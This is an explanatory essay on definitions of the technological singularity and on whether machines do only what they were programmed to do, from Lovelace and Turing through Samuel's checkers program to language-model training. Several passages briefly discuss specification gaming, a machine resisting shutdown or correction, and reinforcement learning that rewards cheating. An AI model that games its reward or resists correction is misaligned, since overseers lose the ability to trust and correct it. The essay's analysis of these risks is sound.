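# Is the technological singularity the point where machines stop doing only what they were programmed to do?

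## What the singularity is and how its definitions differ

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point in history, after which human affairs would not continue as before. It would be caused by an intelligence greater than any that exists today, either in machines or in humans enhanced by technology. The idea dates from the 1950s, and people still use the word to mean different things. Some mean the day when machines become cleverer than people, others a period of very fast technical change, and others the moment when a machine stops following its instructions. Whether the singularity is still in the future can depend on the definition. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, claimed in July 2026 that it had already arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026).

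### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity is undefined or stops behaving smoothly. For example, 1/x has no value at x = 0, and it grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero from above. Something that doubles every year becomes very large but never infinite. But if the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Real quantities do not become infinite, so a formula with a finite-time singularity must stop describing a real quantity accurately before that time.

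Physicists use the word "singularity" for a breakdown in space and time. A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that nothing can leave it, not even light. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, implies that a typical black hole has a singularity at its centre, where the theory's quantities stop making sense. Textbooks such as Lumen Learning's *Black Holes* describe it as a place of infinite density and zero volume. The event horizon is the boundary around it. No signal from inside that boundary can get out, so nobody outside can see in. People who apply the picture to technology often have the event horizon in mind more than the singularity. They mean that nobody can see beyond the event before it happens, and that there is no way back afterwards.

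### How the word came into talk of technology

The earliest known use of "singularity" in connection with technology is in Ulam's (1958) memoir *John von Neumann*, about the Hungarian-American mathematician who did early work on the theory of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend, about how technology and ways of living were changing ever faster. The change seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as people knew it could not go on.

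Much depends on that one sentence, but it is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Von Neumann had died in February 1957, and Ulam paraphrased a conversation, without quotation marks, in an article of nearly fifty pages. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described the first draft as written in haste to meet a deadline. Nobody can now tell how much of the wording is von Neumann's. Later accounts have made the attribution seem more certain. Sheposh (2024), in the reference article *Technological singularity*, dates von Neumann's use of the term to 1958, a year after his death. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, gives a second version, in which progress becomes "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated", but rightly calls it "alleged".

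Ulam's sentence concerns the pace of change in general, and it also makes no mention of thinking machines. It follows a remark about whether future generations would still care for abstract science. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who did most to popularise the term, observed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not of a superhuman intellect.

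*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a study for a London think tank called the Sapience Project, traces the term "singularity" to black holes rather than mathematics. That is probably wrong for Ulam's sentence, because "essential singularity" is a technical term in the calculus of complex numbers. It means a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. For example, e^(1/z) has an essential singularity at zero: it grows without limit as z approaches zero through positive numbers, but shrinks towards zero as z approaches through negative numbers. One page later, Ulam wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". Mathematicians use analytic continuation to extend a function beyond the region where they know it, but they cannot extend it across a singularity. Ulam did not link the two remarks, but in both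 he treated history as a function that one might or might not be able to extend. Eden's reading fits Vinge much better, since Vinge compared the event to the centre of a black hole in a 1983 magazine essay.

### Five criteria

Since then the word has acquired at least five different marks of recognition, which it helps to name.

Under the *programming criterion*, the singularity is the point where machines stop doing only what they were programmed to do. *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter from the futurist publisher Transpolitica, describes a version in which an AI becomes aware of itself and may then disregard its original instructions.

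The *predictability criterion* defines the singularity as the point beyond which humans cannot foresee what happens. Vinge, who is usually cited for this view, argued that minds greater than ours would make our models of the future useless.

Under the *control criterion*, the singularity is the point where humans can no longer direct, correct or stop machines or technical change. Mucci's *What is the technological singularity?*, published by IBM, defines it as technological growth that has become "uncontrollable and irreversible".

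Under the *ability criterion*, the singularity occurs when machines pass a stated level of ability, usually the human level. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* quotes the Singularity Institute, a research group, which defined the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence".

The *growth criterion* is met when machines improve themselves, or technology advances, at a runaway rate. In 2005, for example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil described a period of change so fast that it would transform human life irreversibly.

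Most writers mix these criteria. Mucci's explanation, for example, includes loss of control, unpredictable change, machines that surpass human thinking and machines that improve themselves. Mixing them does no harm if they all happen together, but they might not. A machine could outdo every human at research and still follow every order. Technological progress could speed up just as forecasters had predicted years before. People could also lose control of a fairly stupid system if it copied itself quickly enough. Without further argument, then, evidence that one criterion is met is only weak evidence that the others are.

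### What the surveys of definitions found

Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected nine meanings of the term from the literature. His list does not follow the five criteria, but most of its entries are close to one of them.

| Meaning | What marks the singularity | Nearest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, with economic and social change tied to it | Growth |
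| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of better technology | Growth |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Growth |
| Emergence of superintelligence | A mind far beyond the human level appears | Ability |
| Prediction horizon | Present knowledge no longer allows any forecast | Predictability |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | None |
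| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection makes the system unstable, until a crisis | None |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down | Growth |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite in finite time | Growth |

Five of the nine definitions are about growth, but they differ on its direction, since one of them, the inflexion point, is the moment when acceleration ends. Sandberg found few people, if any, who believed in the last entry, and complained that the word "singularity" leads critics to assume that somebody is predicting an infinite quantity and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He reduced the list to three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. In I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, machines design better machines in a runaway process,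 which would produce a mind far beyond the best humans.

Even those three definitions may not be compatible. According to Danaylov, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that Kurzweil's practice of extending trend lines past the arrival of superhuman intelligence is hard to reconcile with Vinge's view that nobody can see beyond that point. According to AISafety.info, a site that introduces readers to the risks of AI, researchers who work on aligning AI with human aims no longer use the word "singularity" much, and earlier writers used it inconsistently.

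After several years of conferences and an edited book on the subject, Eden concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features. The first is superintelligence, meaning minds so far above ours that an IQ score would no longer measure anything useful. The second is acceleration, a rising rate of growth in some quantity. Depending on the account, that quantity may be intelligence itself, computing power per dollar, economic output, or even the flow of energy through matter. The third is discontinuity, a break in human history that takes a few hours in some accounts and decades in others.

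This finding deserves some caution, because an account that lacked one of the features could be dismissed as not "careful". Eden also discusses a dissenter, the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, arguing that on a cosmic scale the next step is no more important than earlier ones. Still, the list is a useful description of what serious proponents have meant, and it includes neither "machines stop obeying their program" nor "humans lose control". Eden does discuss control at length, but as an open question about what would follow from superintelligence, and some of the proposals discussed there are for keeping a superintelligence under control. Neither idea is a defining feature in Sandberg's nine meanings.

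There is good reason to leave programs out of the definition, because enhanced humans could bring about the singularity without any machine departing from its program. Eden distinguishes a singularity of artificial intelligence from one of humans who become superintelligent by merging with technology. Vinge also included biological improvement of the human brain among four possible routes to the singularity.

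### Where the programming criterion comes from

The criterion appears in popular explanations, usually in passing, rather than in the work of theorists. Sheposh lists "a computer that becomes self-aware and can program itself" among the variations of the singularity, and later adds that even advanced computers mostly depend on instructions from humans. A HowStuffWorks article introducing Vinge's idea to general readers describes present machines as tools that cannot "make decisions outside of their programming", then raises the question of how long this will last. Neither source quite defines the singularity as the moment when this changes, though a reader could easily infer it. Transpolitica comes closest to stating the idea plainly, but only reports it as something "sometimes said" and calls it unhelpful.

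No major theorist appears to have proposed, in these words, that the singularity is the point where machines stop doing only what they were programmed to do. None of the sixteen definitions in Danaylov's list, which date from 1847 to the present century, uses this criterion. The futurist John Smart comes closest. In his account, technological change may become "fully autonomous in its self-development", but this is one of three alternatives, and it describes technology developing without human help, which is different from a machine breaking with its instructions.

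Films are a more likely source of the idea's appeal. Eden argues that Hollywood has fixed the public image of the singularity as a revolt of hostile robots, and that nearly all serious authors reject this image because they see no reason why a machine would spontaneously develop human traits such as malice. The danger they describe comes from a machine that pursues some goal competently and is indifferent to people. Transpolitica similarly objects that the threats and opportunities come from greater intelligence, whether or not the machine has become self-aware. Both objections apply more to the story of machines becoming self-aware than to the criterion, because one can drop self-awareness and still ask whether machines do only what they were programmed to do.

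To ask whether machines do only what they were programmed to do, we need to know what a program is, and today's machines differ from those of 1958 in that respect. Suppose an engineer wants a computer to sort junk mail. In a hand-written program, the engineer writes rules such as "if a message mentions a lottery and the sender is not in the address book, move it to the junk folder." When the computer misfiles a message, somebody can find the line responsible and change it.

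For a *learned model*, the engineer instead writes a formula that gives every word a number and adds the numbers up, with a high total meaning junk. A second piece of code, the training procedure, then works through thousands of messages that people have already sorted. It slightly raises the numbers of the words in a junk message if the total is too low, and slightly lowers them in a legitimate message if the total is too high. After enough rounds, the formula sorts new mail well, using numbers that nobody chose. With a few hundred words, a person could still read the numbers and see roughly why a message was sorted as it was. This becomes very hard with the large language models behind chatbots, which have billions of numbers, a far more complicated formula, and several stages of training, first on predicting text and then on rewards for good answers.

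In a wide sense, a program is the instructions a computer carries out, whether a person wrote them or a training procedure produced them, so both systems run programs. In a narrow sense, a program is a set of rules that somebody wrote down, and the learned junk filter already sorts mail by something other than such rules. HowStuffWorks' remark about decisions outside a machine's programming can be true in the wide sense and false in the narrow one.

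### Four tests of a definition

Physics offers a precedent for comparing so many candidate definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), everyone agrees that general relativity allows singularities, but there is widespread disagreement about how to define them. A natural idea is to look for paths through spacetime that simply stop, so that a traveller would reach the end after a finite time. If every such path counts, even the flat, empty spacetime of special relativity is singular, because a traveller whose acceleration grows without limit can follow one there. Counting only the paths of travellers in free fall is too narrow, because it leaves out a spacetime in which an astronaut with a finite supply of fuel could come to an abrupt end. Most physicists now use a definition that avoids the first problem with a specially constructed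 measure of length, but the physical meaning of that measure is obscure.

Definitions of the technological singularity can go wrong in much the same ways, and four tests catch most of the failures.

A definition of the singularity should pick out a point that could be dated at least roughly. "Singularity" is a word for a point, and a turning point that nobody could date would be hard to tell from the ordinary course of history. Transpolitica allows the change to take up to a decade, which seems fair for an event on this scale. A smooth curve that looks equally steep from every year on it doesn't meet this standard, because no period stands out as the turning point.

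The definition should also be possible to meet, but not so broad that trivial cases already meet it. According to Transpolitica, Singularity University, a teaching organisation for business and technology, uses the word for any rapid disruption by a new technology, such as digital cameras replacing film. By that standard, there have been dozens of singularities. Defining the singularity as infinite progress has the opposite problem, because it would never arrive.

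A definition should also be relevant to the hopes and fears that drew people to the idea. They hoped for an end to disease and ageing, or feared that humans would lose their place or their lives. A definition can be exact without being relevant. For instance, one could date the first computer program to alter a line of its own code without learning anything about the future of the human race. Relevance is hard to combine with the other tests, because the things people care about most, such as whether human life has changed beyond recognition, tend to be the hardest to date or measure.

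Finally, a definition should let two observers with the same evidence agree on whether it has been met. A week after the report of Altman's claim, van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, described two South African experts who agreed on the test but disagreed on the verdict. Agreeing on the wording is evidently not enough. The definition also has to specify what would count as evidence, such as which tasks a machine must do, how well, and with how much human help.

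## What it means for a machine to do only what it was programmed to do

Whether a machine does only what it was programmed to do depends on whether we compare its behaviour with the user's instructions, the program itself, or the result its owners wanted. People who argue about the question often switch between these comparisons without noticing. A cash machine that refuses to pay out £300 from an account holding £200 does not do what the customer asks, but it does exactly what it was programmed to do. If a programmer had typed a plus sign for a minus by mistake, so that every withdrawal raised the balance, the machine would still follow its program exactly, though nobody at the bank wanted that result.

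### Five senses of the phrase

The claim that a machine does only what it was programmed to do can be understood in five senses. *Execution* means that the machine carries out its instructions, whoever or whatever produced them. *Authorship* means that a person wrote the rules behind the behaviour, so a junk filter whose numbers came from training satisfies execution but not authorship. *Foresight* means that the programmer could have foreseen the behaviour, and *intention* means that the programmer wanted it. *Obedience* means that the machine does what its present operator orders, and that operator may never have met the programmer.

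A machine can do only what it was programmed to do in one sense but not in another. A computer that draws lottery numbers does what its programmer wrote and wanted, but it would be useless if anyone could foresee the draw. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), a paper on whether machines can think, the British mathematician Alan Turing discussed computers with a random element, such as an instruction that amounts to throwing a die. Some people said such computers had free will, though Turing preferred not to use the phrase.

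Execution is the hardest of the five to break. The part of a computer that Turing called the control makes sure that the machine carries out its instructions correctly and in order, and engineers build it so that this necessarily happens. Execution breaks only through what Turing called "errors of functioning", in which an electrical or mechanical fault makes the machine depart from its design. He distinguished these from "errors of conclusion", in which a machine in perfect order prints something false.

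A program that rewrites itself still does only what it was programmed to do, because it does the rewriting by following its instructions. Turing knew that a machine with changing rules might sound like a contradiction. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, while the rules that govern the changes stay fixed. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, which contains the procedure for its own amendment.

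### Lovelace, Turing and surprise

The dispute began before any computer existed. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. Punched cards would have carried its orders, including orders to repeat a group of operations or to switch from one process to another when some condition arose. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", though it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, it could follow an analysis but could not anticipate mathematical truths.

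Turing pointed out in a footnote that the word "only" is not in this passage, though people often remember it as the claim that a machine can do *only* what we tell it to do. Lovelace's remark about ordering means that the engine can carry out any procedure we can specify, and the limit comes from her remark about originating. Her words "know how to" suggest that somebody must have worked out the method first, so authorship is probably the closest of the five senses to what she meant.

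Turing had several replies to Lovelace's remark. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had already observed that it did not rule out future machines that could learn. Turing added that Babbage's Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. If any digital machine could ever think for itself, then the Analytical Engine, suitably enlarged and programmed, could have done so too. Lovelace had no evidence that would have led her to believe this.

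Turing answered the complaint that machines never do anything really new by saying that people cannot be sure they do either. A person's original work may have grown out of what a teacher taught them, or may result from applying well-known principles. Most humans may also fail a test of originality strict enough to exclude every machine.

Turing thought it a better objection that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, largely because he did his own calculations in a hurry. The objection wrongly assumes that a person who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can know every instruction in a program but very few of its results. Turing also had a small program on the Manchester computer, one of the earliest, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the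 answers to predict the next one. Whether an answer can be predicted therefore depends on who is predicting it, since Turing could have worked out by hand an answer that an onlooker could not guess.

Turing's last reply was about learning. He proposed writing a program for a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it, partly by rewards and punishments. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine, but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing thought this made it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. He had taught one such machine a few things, but thought his method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. This reply goes deeper than the one about surprise, because a machine shaped by teaching works partly by rules that no person wrote, whereas being surprised after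 hurried arithmetic shows only a failure of foresight.

Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, objects that Turing replaced the question of whether machines can originate anything with the question of whether they can surprise us. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), she points out that rainbows can astonish people too. She tests the distinction on "move 37", a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo whose value no expert had anticipated. It forced experts to reconsider their understanding of Go, yet it was one of the many moves that the rules allow. In *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, Delacroix calls the move "generative" but not "original". It required only operational autonomy, which a pupil who has mastered long division also has. Originating something requires creative autonomy, the ability to question shared expectations and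 rework them while remaining intelligible to the people who hold them.

She is right about surprise, which depends on the onlooker as much as on the machine. But creative autonomy is a much higher standard than the programming criterion requires. If nobody had considered the move before, then nobody programmed AlphaGo to play it, in the sense of devising or foreseeing it, whether or not the move counts as original. A grandmaster who plays brilliantly within the rules of chess would also lack creative autonomy, but nobody concludes that the grandmaster is carrying out someone else's program.

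The same exchange continues over today's language models. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) treats the claim that these models "only replicate patterns" as a Lovelace objection. It answers that researchers are often surprised when a model finds the same themes in their data as human analysts did. This answer has the same weakness as Turing's reply about surprise. It is also weak because finding what people have already found is evidence that a model is capable, but not that it can originate anything.

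### A checkers program that learned to beat its author

The best early evidence came from checkers. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, worked on machine learning in his spare time and described the results in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). He completed his first learning program in 1955, and it appeared on television in February 1956. Checkers suited him because its rules are simple but nobody knew a method that guaranteed at least a draw. He estimated that exploring every path through the game would take 10²¹ centuries, even at three moves per billionth of a second.

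So the program looked only a few moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score. It then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that lowered the score most, and picked the move with the best guaranteed result. The score was a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f is a feature of the position, such as mobility (how freely one side can move compared with the other) or control of the centre. Each w is a weight that sets how much that feature counts. Samuel listed 38 possible features, and the program used 16 at a time. He did not supply the weights, or even say whether a given feature was good or bad.

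The program found the weights by playing. At each turn, it looked ahead from the current position to calculate a new score, then compared this with the score it had given the position one move earlier. The new score was more reliable because it took more of the game into account. If it was higher, the old score had been too low, and the features that had counted in the program's favour should have had more weight. The program kept a running average for each feature, adding a +1 when the feature had pointed in the direction of the correction and a −1 when it had pointed the other way. The feature with the highest average got the largest weight. A feature that repeatedly ranked last went to the back of the reserve list, and another replaced it.

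An example with invented numbers shows how changing the weights can change the program's move. The pieces are level and only two features matter. Move A gives +3 for mobility and −1 for the centre, and move B gives −1 for mobility and +2 for the centre. At first both weights are 1, so A scores 3 − 1 = 2, B scores −1 + 2 = 1, and the program plays A. Some games later, the running average is 0.5 for the centre and 0.2 for mobility, a ratio of 2.5. Samuel's rule turned any ratio from 2 up to 3 into a ratio of 2² = 4 between the weights. With a weight of 4 on the centre and 1 on mobility, A scores 3 − 4 = −1 and B scores −1 + 8 = 7, so the program now plays B in the same position. No line of the program specifies move B or makes the centre count four times as much as mobility.

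For practice, the program played against itself as two players, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during a game, while Beta kept its own fixed. When Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring. When Alpha failed too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero so that it wouldn't stay stuck. In the first 28 games, the program discarded and replaced 29 features, and at least 20 different ones held the largest weight at some point. Opponents at first called the program "tricky but beatable" and later called it a better-than-average player.

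According to Samuel, the program could learn to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. This does not mean that it played very well. After those 28 games it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one, and the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* judges that it never lived up to its publicity. But a mediocre player's moves are evidence too, as long as nobody chose them in advance. The five senses give different verdicts on move B:

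| Sense | Did the program do only what it was programmed to do? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Yes | Every addition and comparison followed an instruction |
| Authorship | Partly | Samuel wrote the features and the rule for adjusting weights, but play set the weights |
| Foresight | No, in practice | Samuel would have had to work through all the earlier games by hand |
| Intention | Yes, broadly | Samuel wanted it to win, and had no view about this move |
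| Obedience | Yes | The operator asked for a game of checkers and got one |

Samuel had to take some trouble to make his checkers program do what he intended. He fixed the piece-advantage term himself and described it, in effect, as one of the instructions that defined the machine's task. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to play "give-away" checkers, getting better and better at losing its pieces.

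He describes another danger in a footnote. The learning procedure was designed to make earlier scores agree with later ones. A program could make them agree perfectly by counting the squares on the board, because that number never changes, but it would learn nothing about checkers. The fixed term prevented this. Without it, the machine could have followed every instruction and met its measure of success while doing something its programmer did not want.

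### Wiener against Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that only what has been put into a machine can come out of it. He wrote that people took comfort from this belief because it seemed to imply that humans could always step in and change what a machine was doing. He held that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limitations.

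Wiener's main example was checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, learning programs could clearly beat the people who had programmed them, and so, he wrote, they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. He thought they showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy. He conceded that the list of features such a program could consider might be rigid, and that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, though he feared that this understanding could come too late to be of use.

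Samuel replied in *Science* that September, in a piece abridged in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what has been put in. Any "intentions" it seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer specified. Samuel argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

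Samuel and Wiener seem to contradict each other, but they were mostly using different senses of "what it was programmed to do". Samuel was defending the claim that a machine only executes its instructions and, less securely, the claim that it does only what its programmer intended. Wiener was denying that the programmer can foresee what the machine will do, and so denying the detailed control that depends on foresight. Neither disputed the other's facts. Samuel had himself reported that the program learned to outplay its author, and Wiener never suggested that it broke an instruction. Wiener's claim that the program escaped control does seem strong, since its operator could return it by hand to an earlier state. The claim is defensible only because he specified "completely effective" control. Samuel could stop or reset the program, but he could not have told it which move to make and still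 expected it to play better than he did.

The remaining disagreement is about what it means to put something into a machine. Samuel put in a procedure, and the rest came from the games. If everything that follows from a procedure and its data counts as put in, then Samuel's claim is true of every working computer and always will be. But by the same standard, a mathematician who states some axioms has already put in every theorem that others later prove from them, and few people would say that. Turing had objected in 1950 to the idea that merely working out consequences has no value.

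Samuel's point about subsidiary intentions is also weaker than it looks. Counting the squares would have followed from the goal he set and the rules he specified, but it would have defeated his purpose. A machine can therefore carry out its programmer's instructions and still produce a result the programmer would not want.

The idea that people are mechanical is not absurd either. Turing compared the search for the real mind to peeling an onion. We strip away each operation we can explain mechanically, and may find nothing left at the end. He did not present this as a proof, but anyone who takes it seriously can reasonably accept the second half of Samuel's dilemma.

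Samuel never changed his mind. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting on a paper Wiener wrote in the early 1950s, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings. In the paper itself, Wiener had attributed the danger of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than to any independent will. Samuel thought that conclusion still valid, so the two men had once agreed on whether machines have wills of their own.

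### The Lovelace Test

Three researchers later tried to turn Lovelace's remark into a test that a machine could pass or fail. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, argued that Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, rewards trickery. They wanted a test that depended on how much a machine's designer understands. As Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, restates it, an artificial agent *a* with designer *h* passes if and only if:

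- *a* produces an output *o*;
- *a* produces *o* by processes it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error;
- *h*, or someone with *h*'s knowledge and resources, cannot explain how *a* produced *o*.

*The Lovelace Test Responds*, by the blogger tra38, quotes an example of what the conditions are meant to exclude. A robot on an assembly line attaches a spare tyre to the bumper by mistake, and some designers see it as the beginnings of a new kind of car. Nobody would credit the robot with originating it. If the cause was a hardware fluke, the second condition excludes it. But a robot with a programming bug may repeat the mistake all day, so only the third condition excludes that case, since a programmer who found the bug could explain the tyre.

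Surprising the programmer is therefore not enough to show that a machine has done more than it was programmed to do. The engineer Robert Marks makes this explicit in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, where the test is whether the programmer can explain the result afterwards. This is a real improvement on Turing's version, which relies on whether the programmer could predict the result. Samuel's program would fail Marks's test because, although Samuel could not have predicted move B, he could have printed out the weights afterwards and redone the sums.

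Whether learned models pass the test depends almost entirely on what "explain" means. Riedl reports the criticism that nothing can pass, because anyone with the resources to build an agent could, given time, also explain its output. On this view even learning systems fail, since one could work out what data they would have needed. On the more natural reading, an explanation has to show, in terms a person can follow, why the machine produced this output rather than another. Large learned models then pass constantly, because their designers can replay every multiplication and still be unable to give the reason for a particular word. This makes passing too easy. The test does not require the output to be any good, so a junk filter with a billion parameters would pass by misfiling a birthday greeting.

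Dating the singularity by this test is also odd because a machine's result depends on what its designers know. If researchers found a better way to interpret the numbers inside a model, a machine that had passed the test could later fail it without having changed.

Some accounts also consider intention. Vice describes the test as requiring an output that the agent "was not engineered to produce". This requirement makes it easy to fail almost any agent. Mind Matters, a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, argues that when the language model GPT-3 learned to generate interesting responses, it was doing what its programmers intended. That is true, but the description is so broad that it also covers responses that would have horrified the programmers.

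Riedl's own version leaves out the designer. A human evaluator picks a type of work and sets requirements for it, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and his girlfriend saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The machine passes if it meets the requirements and a referee considers the task realistic for an average person. In 2014 no story-writing program could pass. Today's chatbots produce such stories in seconds, which shows how much machine ability has improved in twelve years, but not whether the machines are doing only what they were programmed to do.

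### Machines that become self-aware

In the most dramatic version of the programming criterion, a machine becomes aware of itself and then disregards its instructions. This version draws on a story older than computers. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* traces the idea of machines that become conscious and turn on their makers to 1872 and the novelist Samuel Butler, whose warnings Wiener also took seriously.

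David Wood, the futurist who wrote the Transpolitica chapter, rejects this version as a definition. His most useful reason is that "self-awareness" can mean either the ability to examine one's own code, model one's own performance and design improvements, or having conscious thoughts and feelings, as mammals do. Self-examination could make AI improve faster than people expected and change how it operates in ways nobody anticipated. This could happen without consciousness, so Wood sees no reason to include consciousness in the definition.

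History supports the distinction. Turing wrote in 1950 that machines could soon help to write their own programs and modify them after observing the results of their own behaviour. Five years later, Samuel's program was doing a little of this by tracking how well its scores held up and changing its weights accordingly. It examined itself in a narrow sense, but there is no reason to think it felt anything.

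Consciousness would also make a poor marker because outsiders cannot observe it directly. Turing remarked that, on the most extreme view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine. If consciousness were the marker, two people with the same evidence could disagree forever about whether the singularity had happened.

The story also depends on confusing carrying out instructions with obeying people. Self-awareness would not let a computer act without following instructions, because any process that led it to "disregard" them would itself consist of instructions the computer was carrying out. A self-aware machine could refuse a human's orders, but so could a machine with no awareness, as the cash machine does.

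### When each sense would date the singularity

If a machine does only what it was programmed to do whenever it executes its instructions, it stops doing so only when its hardware fails. Nobody considers such a failure the singularity, and the first burned-out valve would already have qualified. If hardware failures are excluded, the singularity can never happen. Execution is therefore a poor basis for defining the singularity, because a definition should be possible to meet without trivial cases already meeting it.

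If "what it was programmed to do" means what the programmer intended, this definition places the singularity at the first bug, which in working computers means the 1940s at the latest. The date could be even earlier, since the University of Oslo Library credits Lovelace with finding an error in Babbage's equations and suggests that she may have been the world's first debugger, although his machine had not been built.

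Suppose a machine stops doing only what it was programmed to do when it does something its programmers did not foresee. If that point is the singularity, it had come by 1950, when Turing reported that machines often took him by surprise. If the machine must also learn, the singularity had come by 1955, and human affairs went on much as before.

If the test is obedience and every refusal counts as disobedience, machines passed the point just as early. Samuel's program checked each move that its human opponent entered and rejected the illegal ones. Programmers build in such refusals on purpose, and people usually welcome them. People fear a machine that refuses a legitimate order to stop, or that resists correction by those responsible for it. That fear is relevant to the future of the human race, but it is about losing control, and it would be just as serious if somebody had deliberately programmed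 the machine to resist.

A defender of the programming criterion might reply that the senses should count only in combination, leaving out execution because every working machine executes its program. A machine would then have to do something that nobody wrote, foresaw, wanted or ordered. This excludes the lottery computer and the cash machine, but not a learning program with a mistake in its training. If Samuel had got the sign of the piece-advantage term wrong, his program would have met this condition in the 1950s by giving away its pieces. The defender could also require the behaviour to have enormous consequences, but then the size of the consequences would mark the turning point, and departing from programming would be only one way to reach it.

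The sense that has changed most since the 1950s is authorship, the idea that people wrote the rules a machine follows. It stopped being entirely true when Turing taught his child machine and Samuel's program set its own weights, but the exception was small. Samuel wrote several thousand instructions by hand, and the program adjusted only sixteen weights at a time as it played. A large language model has billions of numbers set by training and comparatively little handwritten code. No single year in between stands out as the one when machines stopped following rules that people had written.

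## What systems that learn show about the programming criterion

Training, rather than a programmer, determines most of what a language model does. Training happens in stages, and people control different things at each stage.

### How training replaces written rules

A language model is a very large formula. It takes in text, divided into words and pieces of words called tokens, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. Engineers choose the formula's shape and size, but not the values of the billions of numbers in it, called parameters. These start out random, so an untrained model produces gibberish.

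Prediction comes first. The engineers collect a huge amount of text, and the training procedure works through it, comparing the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next. It measures the error with a short formula:

loss = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. For each parameter, the procedure calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

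Suppose a text begins "She put the kettle on the", and the model gives "stove" a probability of 50%, "hob" 30% and "table" 20%. The text continues with "hob", so the loss is −ln(0.3), or about 1.20. The model computes a score for each word, and the probabilities are proportional to e raised to those scores. The procedure raises the correct word's score by 1 minus its probability, and lowers each other word's score by that word's probability. That adds 0.7 to "hob" and takes 0.5 from "stove" and 0.2 from "table". The model now gives "hob" about 56%, and the loss falls to 0.57. Real training takes much smaller steps, and it changes the parameters that produce the scores, not the scores directly, so a correction to one sentence affects many others.

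After a vast number of these corrections, the model can write grammatical English, translate and do some arithmetic, although nobody gave it rules for any of these tasks. It also learns its features during training, whereas Samuel wrote the list of features that his checkers program could weigh.

At this point the model can only continue text, and it may answer a question with a list of similar questions. Developers therefore train it on sample conversations with good answers, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward based on how the attempt is graded. The grader may be, for example, a program that checks the answer or a second model. In one common version, the model tries the same problem several times. If one attempt in four is right, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes every token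 of the right attempt more probable, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and every token of the three wrong ones less probable, with a weight of 0.25. Because the reward covers the whole attempt, training also reinforces any lucky guess or cheating in the successful one.

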